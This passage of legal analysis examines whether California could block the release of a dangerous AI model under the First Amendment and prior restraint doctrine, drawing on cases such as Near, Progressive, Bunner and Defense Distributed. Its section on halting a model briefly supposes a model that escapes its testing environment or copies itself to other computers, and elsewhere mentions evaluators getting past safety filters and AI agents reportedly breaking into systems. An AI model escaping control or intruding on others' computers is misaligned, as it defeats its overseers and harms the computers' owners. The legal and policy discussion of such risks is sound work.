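The judge could instead set an expiry date. The attorney general would then have to return with new evidence to keep the model off the market. If the order had no expiry date, the developer would have to show why it should end.

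## Does the First Amendment protect the release of a model?

The First Amendment probably protects some of what a developer releases, but no court seems to have recognized a right to release an AI model. Whether the First Amendment would protect a release depends largely on why the state wants to stop it. An order blocking the release would mostly restrict conduct if the concern is that the model breaks into other people's computers, but it would look more like censorship if the concern is what the model tells people.

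Published commentary does not seem to have applied free-speech law to the October letter. The closest debate was over SB 1047 in 2024. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article on the law and national security site Lawfare, called the First Amendment criticism of the bill "quite weak", although its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

### What an order would restrict

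A developer could argue that an order restricted any of four things:

- source code, the human-readable programs that developers write to train and run a model
- the model's weights
- its outputs, such as text, images and computer code
- users' right to receive those outputs

An order against one model could leave the developer free to publish its source code and research papers. The order would affect publication of the weights only if the developer wanted to share them. Most leading developers sell access through their own servers, so the First Amendment dispute would usually be about the model's outputs and its users.

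If the order did restrict speech, the judge would have to decide how closely to examine it. Courts use three main levels of review.

| Level of review | When it applies | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary review** | The rule does not restrict speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate goal |
| **Intermediate scrutiny** | The rule burdens speech, but for reasons unrelated to the message | An important goal, and not much more burden on speech than the goal requires |
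| **Strict scrutiny** | The rule targets speech because of its content | A compelling goal, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

Under intermediate scrutiny, courts review injunctions slightly more strictly than statutes. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside an abortion clinic, the US Supreme Court held that an injunction may burden no more speech than necessary.

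A rule can affect a lot of speech without triggering strict scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States, where it had about 170 million users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting users' data.

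Strict scrutiny is much harder to satisfy. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but they did not prove that the games caused it, and the Court held that the state had to bear the risk of uncertainty. An evaluator's estimate that a model had a 2% chance of enabling a disaster could face the same objection.

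### Source code

The argument that code is speech comes largely from 1990s disputes over encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but federal export rules required him to get a license first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for him. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely and to let colleagues check them. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs.

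The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they ruled, the government let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code online to show how computers work, and he challenged the export rules that restricted this. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes computers do things. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

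*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to an attorney general because the Second Circuit upheld an injunction against distributing software. The defendant had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can use code to speak to each other, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did on a computer. It also held that instructions a programmer gives only to a computer are never protected speech. In 2003, at an earlier stage of the *Bunner* case, the California Supreme Court also treated an order against DVD software as content-neutral.

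The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* makes it harder for a developer to rely on these cases. It concerned computer files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened a Texas company with legal action under public nuisance and negligence law unless it stopped publishing the files for state residents. The legislature then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

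The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming First Amendment protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A judge should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The court rejected the comparison to musical scores because a score, unlike code, has no purely functional use. It also remarked that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate coders' freedom of expression.

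But the Third Circuit did not decide whether the gun files were speech. The company had listed file types without explaining what the files contained or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add details. An AI developer's lawyers would presumably provide such details about its model.

The ruling does not bind California courts, and the US Supreme Court may review it. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices requested a response, which suggests that at least one of them was interested in the case. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket lists no decision on whether to hear the case (US Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*,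 2026).

### Model weights

A model's weights seem less like speech than source code does. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that people generally use weights to make a computer run a model, not to exchange ideas. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow a short program, but even an expert can't understand a model by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights.

A developer might reply that the weights convey information about how the model works. Rozenshtein answers with an example from Orin Kerr, another legal scholar. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, almost every object would count as speech, because almost every object conveys information about itself.

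Some civil-liberties groups favor more protection for weights. According to Rozenshtein, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the software organization Mozilla led a 2024 comment warning a federal agency that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to the same agency, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

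Rozenshtein's argument is less convincing when a developer publishes weights for research. Researchers study weights with software tools, and a developer could say, as Bernstein did, that it wanted others to check its results. In response to a similar point about scientific data, Rozenshtein argues that weights are still used primarily to run the model. Under the Third Circuit's test, protection could depend on the audience. If a hundred researchers studied the weights and a million other people downloaded them just to use the model, a judge might protect sharing them with researchers but not releasing them to everyone.

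Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the state could still win under intermediate scrutiny. A restriction on weights could also violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. Rozenshtein thinks this would seldom matter, because most people use models through the developer's servers. But the order Anthropic proposes could shut off those servers too, which would affect users directly.

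### Outputs in the courts

Developers can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to argue that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. Paradis (2024), discussing the decision, writes that lawmakers' focus on AI models raises significant and even urgent First Amendment questions, at least for large language models. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that *Moody* protects a developer's choices about training data, alignment goals and guardrails.

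However, the majority in *Moody* did not consider feeds that only respond to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about AI. She asked whether a person with free-speech rights would be choosing which posts to remove if a platform told a language model to remove "hateful" posts and let the model decide which ones were hateful. A chatbot raises the same question, because its developer shapes its answers in general but does not select each one.

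In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block content but not its recommendations, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticized the ruling. If higher courts agreed, developers would find it harder to defend a model's automatic responses as editorial choices.

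The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued Google and the developer of a chatbot modeled on a television character after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to the chatbot, killed himself. The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she found that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

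The ruling was narrower than that remark implies. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's site. She also held that the developer could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The free-speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that whether the First Amendment protects AI output has "profound implications for free speech". The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that the judge was wrong.

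Courts have not settled the question since then. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 that bars software developers and others from letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The AI company xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts speech based on its content. A federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

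On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). An appeals court normally considers the challenger's chance of winning before pausing a law, so the judges may have found xAI's argument plausible. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order is therefore weak evidence that AI outputs are speech.

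A second xAI case may matter more in California because it is before the Ninth Circuit. xAI is challenging AB 2013, the state law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March a federal judge refused to block the law but, according to an article in Lawfare, saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision, and that the court had not ruled by 28 November. However, a ruling on forcing a company to publish information might offer little guidance on blocking a model's release.

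OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, which the gunman allegedly planned with help from ChatGPT. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow disputes that defense. The court does not seem to have ruled on it.

### Whose speech is an output?

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI outputs even though AI programs have no rights themselves. It says that developers may have rights in what their programs produce, but that users' rights are probably more important because people use a chatbot's answers to learn and to write things of their own. An article in Lawfare adds that a developer guides its model much as a publisher sets a newspaper's editorial direction.

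Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that the First Amendment does not protect a model's outputs because nobody communicates when a model produces text. A newspaper publisher hires reporters to tell readers something in particular, whereas a general-purpose model can produce almost any opinion, including many that neither the developer nor the user has considered.

Others reach the same result in different ways. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no speech right to receive them. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposal called "speech certainty", under which a statement is speech only if the speaker knows what they are saying when they say it. That rule seems too strict. A poet who draws words from a hat doesn't know how the poem will turn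 out, but a state presumably could not ban the poem for its politics.

The publisher comparison also has a weakness, at least for dangerous abilities, because a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens can hardly claim that instructions for making them are part of its editorial message. The developer could still object that an order against the whole model would suppress many answers it did mean to shape.

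Users' rights are harder for Salib's side to dismiss. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist political mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Barthold argued similarly at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that people alive today have a right to read Aristotle, even though he has no First Amendment rights himself. Atkinson and colleagues could reply that Aristotle and the foreign senders meant to say something, while a model does not.

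Denying all protection to outputs would also have troubling results. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a warning that the government could then require chatbots to recognize only two genders. Judges will probably want to prevent such control over political views. They could protect users against rules aimed at ideas and still let the state stop a model because of what it does.

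Some scholars and advocates take a middle position. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) argues that protection should depend on how closely an output is connected to humans. A court would consider, for example, how much of the training data people wrote and whether the system operated independently of human instructions. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots still have that human connection. At the September panel, Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC said that some of a developer's design choices are expressive but many are not.

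The panelists were less sure about agents. Barthold, who by then worked for the industry group NetChoice, found the case for protecting chatbots fairly straightforward but thought agents complicated it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked what the First Amendment has to do with an agent that buys someone the wrong airline ticket. Several of the dangers that prompted the October letter come from models that take actions, so even people who favor broad protection for chatbots might accept some orders against such models.

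### A model halted for cyberattack ability

If an evaluator found that a model could break into hospital computers on its own, the state would be trying to stop the break-ins and not any message, so its case would resemble *Corley*. The Third Circuit's remark about viruses and ransomware would also support the state's case.

The state might even argue for ordinary review, citing *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). In that case, officials wanted to close an adult bookstore as a nuisance because people were using it for prostitution. The US Supreme Court held that the closure did not call for First Amendment scrutiny, although it would also stop the owner from selling books there. The developer would reply that the owner could sell the same books at another address, whereas users could not get the same model elsewhere. A cautious judge would probably choose intermediate scrutiny.

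Protecting hospitals is an important goal, so the argument would be about how much speech the order stopped. If the developer could remove the danger by keeping the model from connecting to outside computers, an order against all use of the model would probably go too far. In the earlier example of a 2% chance of a $20 billion cyberattack, the judge would have to consider how much speech a three-month delay would prevent, as well as whether the delay was worth $300 million.

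The state would have a harder case if the model only produced explanations of software flaws for people. Security researchers publish such explanations, and an order based on them would depend on the content of the model's output, so the judge might apply strict scrutiny.

### A model halted for help with biological weapons

A model that helps an amateur make a pathogen usually does so by answering questions. Its answers are dangerous because of the information in them, so a rule against them looks content-based. Salib accepts that effective safety laws have to limit what AI systems "say", which is partly why his claim that outputs are not speech matters so much to his argument.

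The state could win even if a court disagreed with Salib. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal ban on giving terrorist groups training or expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held that the ban regulated their speech, because whether it applied depended on what they taught, and that it therefore had to pass a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny. The Court still upheld the ban as applied to them. But it gave considerable weight to the views of Congress and the executive branch on national security, and California's attorney general would probably get less deference.

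Preventing mass deaths would count as a compelling goal. The state would find it harder to show that no less restrictive measure would work. If the developer's filters reliably blocked dangerous answers, the judge would probably refuse to halt the whole model. The state would have a stronger case if evaluators had repeatedly got past the filters.

The attorney general might also argue that the First Amendment does not protect instructions for committing a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer would deny any such intent.

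Some biological abilities are closer to conduct than to speech. A model could control laboratory equipment, or produce a genetic sequence that goes straight into a machine for making DNA. Such a sequence would resemble the files for 3D-printed guns, and under the Third Circuit's test, the developer would have to show that the sequence communicated ideas to someone.

### A model halted for escaping its developer's control

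Free-speech objections would be weakest against an order to stop a model that escapes its testing environment or copies itself to another computer, because a model doing either is not conveying anyone's message or answering a user's question. If the order covered only internal tests of an unreleased model, it would hardly affect users, and a court would probably apply ordinary review.

An escaped agent could also publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a person who gives an AI system the broad goal of defeating politicians who want to regulate AI. The system chooses its own targets and writes its own posts. Readers might claim a right to see such posts, but the state could still stop an escaped agent for running on other people's computers without permission, whatever views it posted.

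If the model were already on sale, customers would lose access to it too, and the developer would have a better argument for intermediate scrutiny. The judge could reduce the effect on customers by forbidding the developer to run the model as an agent but letting people keep chatting with it. This would be reasonable only if the escapes happened when the model was working as an agent.

### When the stated danger is a pretext

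These conclusions assume that the attorney general honestly states the reason for the lawsuit. If officials had attacked a model's political answers and then cited a cyber risk to block it, the developer could argue that they really wanted to suppress its views. A company can also win if the government punishes it for speaking. Anthropic did in August 2026, when a judge found that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That ruling concerned the company's own statements, not a right to release models.

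## Would an injunction be an unlawful prior restraint?

An injunction against an AI model could be an unlawful prior restraint even if the state could punish the developer for the same release afterwards. Suppose a court has decided that the First Amendment gives the release some protection. A California court would probably not treat the injunction as a prior restraint if the state wants to stop the model from breaking into computers. It probably would if the state wants to stop the model from telling people how to make a pathogen, and the state would then need unusually strong evidence.

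Published commentary does not seem to have applied the doctrine to the October letter, so its application here is an inference from older rulings.

### Why courts presume that prior restraints are invalid

Until 1695, English printers needed a license before they could publish. In the following century, the jurist William Blackstone defined freedom of the press as the absence of such restraints, although the state could still punish a publisher afterwards. The difference matters because a court that punishes a publisher can examine what was printed and what harm it did, while a judge who forbids publication has to predict the harm. If the prediction is wrong, the public never sees material that it should have been allowed to see.

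*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) established that courts should presume prior restraints invalid. Jay Near's Minneapolis newspaper had accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. A state law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred Near from publishing one. The US Supreme Court ruled for Near by 5 votes to 4, holding that the state could not silence the newspaper in advance, though the officials could sue for libel. It made no difference that a judge had issued the order or that the state called the newspaper a nuisance. Suing under nuisance law would therefore do little to help California's attorney general overcome a prior restraint objection.

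The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as obscenity and incitement to violence. Under the best-known one, the government may stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

*New York Times v. United States* (1971) showed how narrow the national security exception is. The government wanted to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Court ruled against it 6–3. The majority agreed only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and every justice wrote a separate opinion.

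Justice Potter Stewart thought that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he could not say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan would not have allowed even a temporary order without proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a ship at sea. Some justices stressed that Congress had not authorized such injunctions, and Justice Byron White suggested that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers later.

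The state would fail Stewart's test by a wide margin in the earlier example of a model with a 2% chance of enabling a $20 billion cyberattack. Its case would be stronger under *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), in which the Court considered the seriousness of the danger, discounted by its improbability, which is close to an expected-loss calculation. But the Court still struck down the order limiting news reports about a murder suspect, because the trial judge had only speculated about how the reports would affect jurors.

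### The hydrogen bomb article

The case most like a dispute over a dangerous model is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, it is one of the few times an American court has issued such an injunction against the press.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, spent six months working out the bomb's design from interviews, tours of weapons plants and public documents. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, wanted to publish his article to show that official secrecy did not make the country safer. In February 1979 its editors sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them.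 The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes advanced industry and a team of scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He cited a French team in the 1930s that overlooked a basic point about nuclear chain reactions, a mistake no other physicist noticed for about a year.

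Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and publishing them threatened the government with little more than embarrassment. He called the most vital difference between the cases the existence of a statute that applied to this one. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited people from disclosing such data if they had reason to believe it would injure the United States, and it authorized injunctions. Warren added that he would have issued the injunction even without the statute.

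The judge's main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. A later court could correct a mistake about free speech, but it could not undo the deaths from a war. He also thought that people could debate government secrecy well without the technical details.

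An attorney general could make the same argument about a model that might help someone cause a pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. But his reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon Papers case. Warren said the government had met Stewart's test, yet he found only that the article could speed up another country's program, which falls far short of the certain and immediate damage the test requires.

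Warren's procedure would also worry a developer. He relied on written statements from experts who contradicted one another, and he rejected a suggestion that he appoint a panel of neutral experts. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read the secret evidence, but its editors did not, because they would have had to promise not to publish what they learned. As a result, the lawyers could not discuss parts of the case with them.

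In June the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. A researcher had found two government reports with the key ideas on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren refused in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). The government had declassified the reports by mistake and had since removed them, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read them. Newspaper and magazine articles had mentioned some of the ideas, but only vaguely.

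On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out a similar design as a hobby. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The injunction had lasted almost six months, but no appeals court ruled on it, so the case is weak authority for either side.

The Progressive case also shows the limits of what an injunction can achieve. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the lawsuit had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct. Attackers would similarly learn from a lawsuit over an AI model that the model was worth stealing. The injunction also bound only one magazine, and other people kept working on the same problem, as rival AI developers would.

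### The DVD case

California's attorney general would probably rely more on the California Supreme Court's decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs on his website, partly so that people could watch DVDs on Linux computers. An industry association argued that the program revealed its trade secrets, which a Norwegian programmer had obtained by taking apart licensed software. The trial judge refused a temporary restraining order but later granted a preliminary injunction against posting the program. The injunction still allowed the defendants to link to other sites that had the program, because the judge thought banning links would go too far.

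An appeal court reversed, holding that the program was "pure speech" and the injunction a prior restraint. The state's highest court agreed that the First Amendment covers computer code but disagreed about the injunction. It reasoned in three steps:

1. The order was content-neutral, because the judge had issued it to protect the association's property and not because of any objection to what Bunner was saying.
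2. It therefore had to burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. It met this standard because a trade secret loses its value once someone publishes it.
3. It was not a prior restraint, because it was content-neutral and responded to something unlawful that Bunner had already done.

An attorney general could argue that an order against a hacking model is content-neutral for the same reason, since the state wants to protect other people's computers. The third step is harder to meet, because Bunner had already posted the program, whereas a developer that has not yet released its model may have done nothing unlawful. An order against a model that had already attacked other companies would fit the ruling better. The state could also point out that the court described prior restraints as content-based restrictions, which suggests that neutrality might be enough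 by itself.

The court also found that the program concerned only a private matter, because few people apart from encryption enthusiasts would be interested in what it expressed. A developer could easily distinguish its model on this point, because millions of people discuss subjects such as politics and medicine with chatbots.

Justice Carlos Moreno agreed that courts may sometimes issue such injunctions but thought this one was plainly a prior restraint. In the federal cases that the majority relied on, judges had ordered protesters to keep their distance from abortion clinics but left them free to say what they liked elsewhere. The injunction against Bunner barred him from publishing the program anywhere. Moreno wanted the plaintiff to show that it would probably win, no matter how much harm it would suffer without an order, and he wanted appeal courts to review the evidence for themselves.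 If the speech involved a matter of public concern, the plaintiff's burden would be substantially higher.

The majority had only assumed that the association's trade secret claim was sound, and it sent the case back for the appeal court to check. In 2004, four years after the trial judge issued the order, the appeal court found no evidence that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it. The court held that, without a valid trade secret claim, the injunction burdened more speech than necessary and was an unlawful prior restraint. An attorney general could, like the association, win the main legal argument but lose the case on the evidence if an evaluator's tests turned out to be unreliable.

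The 2003 ruling may also be less secure than it looks. It decided whether an order is content-neutral mainly by looking at the government's purpose. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a law that distinguishes speech by its content is subject to strict scrutiny even if its purpose is harmless. *Reed* concerned a law, not an injunction, but a developer would cite it against a statute that referred to the content of a model's output.

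### California's own free-speech clause

California's constitution lets everyone speak and publish freely, "being responsible for the abuse of this right". In *Dailey v. Superior Court* (1896), the California Supreme Court read those words to mean that the state can punish abuses afterwards but not censor speech beforehand. The court set aside a judge's order forbidding a San Francisco theater to stage a play about a murder while the suspect was on trial. In *Wilson v. Superior Court* (1975), a case about a political candidate's newsletter, the court described the state's clause as broader than the First Amendment.

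The clause might therefore block an order that the First Amendment allows. But in *Bunner* the court saw no reason to reach a different result under the clause than under the First Amendment, at least for a content-neutral injunction that responded to earlier unlawful conduct.

In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a court may forbid someone to repeat statements once it has found them defamatory at trial. Anne Lemen, who lived near a bar in Newport Beach, had told people that it sold alcohol to children and served tainted food. After a trial, the judge found that she had defamed the bar and ordered her not to repeat the statements. The Supreme Court narrowed the order, which had also covered people other than Lemen and would have stopped her from complaining to the authorities.

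A permanent injunction after trial would therefore be easier for the attorney general to defend than the temporary orders that a "pause" suggests. *Balboa* supports an order against publishing a particular set of weights better than it supports an order to stop a chatbot. The court would have examined the weights at trial, but no judge would have seen most of the answers that stopping the chatbot would prevent.

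### How the letter's procedure compares with *Freedman*

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and a court convicted him, although the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the censors could hold up a film for too long before a judge ruled. The Court also set out the safeguards that such a system needs. The table compares those safeguards with the procedure in the October letter, as Stanciuc and Rozen report it.

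| *Freedman* safeguard | October letter, as reported | What a statute could add |
|---|---|---|
| The censor has to go to court and prove that the law does not protect the speech | The attorney general has to sue, but the burden of proof is unclear | A rule that the state bears the burden at every stage |
| Any restraint before a judge rules is short | Apparently none, because the model stays available until a judge rules | A deadline for evaluators, if developers have to wait for them |
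| A final court decision follows promptly | No deadline reported | Deadlines for the trial and any appeal |

The letter's procedure does well on the first two points. But if the order is a prior restraint, the attorney general probably could not use the *IT Corp.* presumption that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant, because the presumption against prior restraints favors the defendant.

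The proposal's weakest point is speed. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction of who will win, and the trial might be a year away. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law on seizing obscene imports only by reading into it deadlines of 14 days for the government to go to court and 60 days for the trial court to decide. A year-long injunction would last about six times as long as the 60-day limit.

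A ban on release would normally stay in force during an appeal, which raises a further problem. In *National Socialist Party v. Skokie* (1977), a case about an injunction against a Nazi march in Illinois, the Supreme Court held that a state that restrains speech in this way must either provide immediate appellate review or suspend the order until the appeal is decided. A California statute would therefore need to provide a fast appeal, because suspending the order would let the developer release the model.

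The attorney general should also avoid seeking an order without first notifying the developer. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Court threw out a restraining order against a white supremacist rally because the judge had issued it without any attempt to notify the organizers. If the state feared that a developer would publish the weights as soon as it heard about the lawsuit, the state would have to convince the court that even a few hours' notice was too much.

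These requirements apply to systems that restrict speech because of its content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for a city's permits for large events in parks, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. But including the safeguards in an AI statute would burden the state only slightly, and would help the state if a court later decided that the statute restricted content.

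### The arguments on each side

A developer would argue that an order against release exactly fits the usual definition of a prior restraint, at least for anyone who planned to publish the weights or use the chatbot.

The developer could add that the order would be broader than the one in *The Progressive*, where the government wanted to remove only the technical passages. An order against a whole model would suppress recipes and history essays along with any dangerous answers, so it would be more like the order in *Near*, which closed a newspaper. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a Texas nuisance law that let judges bar a theater from showing future films because it had shown obscene ones in the past.

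Some legal scholars would probably be most concerned about temporary orders. Moreno's opinion in *Bunner* draws on Martin Redish, who argued in 1984 that a judge should restrain speech before trial only if the need is urgent and the government has a strong case. It also cites a 1998 article by Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh, who thought limiting preliminary injunctions should be an important purpose of prior restraint doctrine. Lemley and Volokh also think the First Amendment probably protects AI outputs, so their views imply that a preliminary injunction against a chatbot should be hard to get. Neither seems to have discussed the October letter.

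The attorney general would reply that the prior restraint doctrine is about censorship, and that the state would object to the model's effects whatever opinions the model expressed. If Rozenshtein is right about weights and Salib about outputs, the doctrine doesn't apply, because nobody's speech is at stake. The state could also argue that the order would leave the developer free to publish research and sell other models. Moreno's objection in the DVD case would then have less force, especially if customers could keep using the developer's previous model.

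The state has the better argument when the danger is something the model does by itself. Nobody would call an order to disconnect a computer virus a prior restraint just because the virus also displayed text. When the danger comes from what people read, the developer has the better argument, and the state would need something like the troop ship exception to win. A model that reliably guided amateurs through making a deadly pathogen might qualify, but one that made an expert's work a little faster probably would not, unless the judge reasoned as Warren did.

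If an order did restrain speech, the developer could also easily show irreparable harm, since courts usually assume it when the government violates the First Amendment. However, the developer should sue quickly. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized the Minnesota ruling against xAI for holding the company's delay of almost three months against it.

### Capability or content

Drafters could improve the state's position by describing what a model can do instead of what it tells people. Suppose one bill lets a court pause any model that "provides instructions for hacking", and another lets a court pause any model that can break into protected computers without human direction. Both might apply to the same model. But a security textbook also provides instructions for hacking, so opponents of the first bill could object that the state was suppressing information.

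SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both conduct and speech. It covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and one that evades its developer's control, both of which are conduct. It also covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon, which usually means answering questions. If the legislature reused this definition for injunctions, a court might apply the prior-restraint doctrine to the part about assistance but not to the others. The legislature should therefore make the parts severable, so that the rest surv
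ive if a court strikes one down.

Minnesota's ban on fake nude images shows the limits of this approach. The law targets a capability, but that capability is producing a certain kind of picture, so xAI can still argue that the law is based on content. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the trial judge thought the balance of harms heavily favored the state, which wanted to protect people from the images. The Eighth Circuit later put the law on hold.

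The wording of a state's request also matters. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida backs its request for limits on OpenAI's new models with evidence of break-ins by the company's agents. In the same motion, Florida objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. A judge could treat the limits on new models as a safety measure, but the objections to ChatGPT concern how a company's product may talk. By combining the two, Florida made it easier for OpenAI to argue that the whole motion is about speech.

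The motion also claims that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such restrictions. That might make a judge more comfortable with the order, but a company does not give up its own First Amendment rights, let alone its users', by calling for a slowdown.

For pathogens, better wording would help only to a limited extent. A statute could refer to test results, such as how much more often amateurs complete a laboratory task with the model than with an internet search. That would give the judge something to measure, but the model would still work by telling people things. The drafters would do better to assume that the strictest test applies. They could require evidence that the model's safeguards fail, and let the judge block only the dangerous capability where that is technically possible. They could also exclude information that is already public in a similar form, as SB 53's definition does. The state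 would then be less likely to spend months defending a secret that, as in 1979, somebody else could publish.

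## May the state halt a model before a judge has ruled?

California could probably let an official shut down a dangerous model and defend the decision in court afterwards. A company normally has a right to a hearing before the government stops its business, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. The law would be most likely to survive a challenge if it defined the emergency narrowly and required a hearing within days of the shutdown.

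Anthropic's October letter would not need the exception, because a judge would decide first. A month later the state's own report recommended using it.

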